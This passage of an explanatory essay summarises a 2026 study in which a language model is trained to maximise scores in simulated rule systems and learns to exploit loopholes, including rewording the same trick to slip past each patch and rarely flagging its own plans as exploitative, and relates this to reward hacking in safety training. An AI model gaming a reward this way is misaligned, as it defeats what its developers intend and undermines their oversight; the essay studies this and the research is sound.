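Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, using 72 simulated rule systems that they built. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations, including rules on drug patents and company insiders' share sales, as they stood before an authority closed known loopholes. Twenty contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and another twenty are the same systems retold in invented worlds.

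Each round of training works as follows:

1. An open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules, the way outcomes earn points, and any patches added so far. The prompt asks for a high score and doesn't mention loopholes.
2. The model writes six plans.
3. A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions from a hidden list, works out the consequences and awards points.
4. A plan that breaks a patch earns no reward. Any other plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the six.
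5. Training adjusts the model towards the better plans. For every loophole that succeeded, Gemini writes a new rule against it, and the rule goes into the next prompt.

In the airline simulation, the trained model proposed "hidden city" ticketing, in which a traveller buys a cheaper flight that connects through her real destination and skips the last leg. It advised her to take only hand luggage, because the airline would send checked bags to the end of the route, and to keep her frequent-flyer account off the booking.

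After ten rounds, the trained model's plans had exploited 61 per cent of the gaps that real amendments later closed, compared with 54 per cent for the untrained model writing 60 plans at once and 43 per cent for the untrained model reading each new patch. Training helped, but the untrained model could already find most of these gaps, perhaps because its training text discusses famous loopholes. Training gave no advantage on the planted loopholes. The trained model found 52 per cent of those in the invented worlds, while the untrained model found 61 per cent in a single pass.

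Another result is better evidence that training can produce a model that searches for failures. Models trained only on the real regulations found more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the settings that contained them, so the skill carried over to rules the models had never seen. Liu and colleagues report a lead of more than 15 percentage points, but that figure is for the best of several saved versions, which probably exaggerates it.

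They then extended five of the simulations from ten rounds to a hundred.

| Rules | Different loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score (first round = 0) | Real amendments whose gap the model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% |
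| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% |

The model found 219 loopholes, against 198 patches, and was still finding more when the runs ended. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches banned the visible form of a trick but not its mechanism. In the drug patent and credit card simulations, the model reworded the same underlying trick to comply with each patch, much as elspood did every year.

The same table contains signs of depletion. Three of the five simulations reached their best score within the first 13 rounds, so later loopholes were worth less. In four of them, no plan passed in the last round, although a single round of six plans is a small sample. The NBA simulation produced only 12 loopholes in 100 rounds, but the model had found just 30 per cent of the known gaps, which shows that a search can stall while many loopholes remain.

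Many of the 65 airline loopholes may also be variants of a few tricks. The airline rules have only ten real amendments, and in the ten-round runs about nine in ten strategies matched a gap that one of them had closed.

### How hard the loopholes were to close

As one of two measures of each loophole's depth, Liu and colleagues had Gemini estimate the smallest number of independent rule changes that would close it. On average, loopholes from the trained model needed about as many changes as those from EvoPrompt, a method that evolves new plans from old ones without training the model.

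They also pooled the strategies from all methods and ran five rounds of patching, closing the most common surviving loophole in each round. Gemini judged which strategies still worked. Strategies from the trained model survived markedly longer, while many of EvoPrompt's stopped working as the patches accumulated. This suggests that training found loopholes that differ more from one another. It is weaker evidence that each loophole was harder to fix, because patching the most common loopholes first lets unusual ones survive longer.

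Changes to training had little effect on how many loopholes the model found. Multiplying the penalties for bad outcomes by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but barely reduced the share of known gaps that the model found. In three high-stakes simulations, the best of several restraints on training lowered that share from 70 to 57 per cent. When asked to judge its own plans, the model flagged only 37 per cent of the loopholes as exploitative. It often refused direct requests to hack a system but almost never refused to pursue a high score by the same means.

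### From simulated rules to safety training

The simulation resembles safety training in that a developer rewards what a scoring rule can measure, which may differ from what the developer wants. The simulation needed no hostile user, and the pressure to find gaps resumed after every patch. This counts against the claim that neutral training has nothing in common with an attacker.

But the patches were sentences in a prompt. Safety training changes the model's parameters, and the experiment didn't test whether that closes more or fewer loopholes. The scoring rule also never changed, so the model kept earning points for the outcomes the patches tried to prevent. A developer who noticed a loophole in real training could change the reward itself. Pope had anticipated this point in the same reply, where he proposed that developers avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admitted that this is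 hard, because developers often use learned reward functions whose exact behaviour they don't know.

Another limitation is the reliance on Gemini's judgments, although people agreed with it on 93 of 100 matches between strategies and real amendments. Liu and colleagues describe their results as evidence for a mechanism, and they tested no leading commercial model. The prompt asked for a high score, so the experiment doesn't show a model adopting a goal of its own.

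The loophole experiment is weak evidence that a trained model's failures do not run out while training keeps rewarding their results. The evidence would be moderate if loopholes had kept accumulating after the researchers corrected the reward. Where neither a person nor the model is searching for failures, Pope's objection holds and the record of software break-ins has little bearing, so developers should look at the failure rate in ordinary use.
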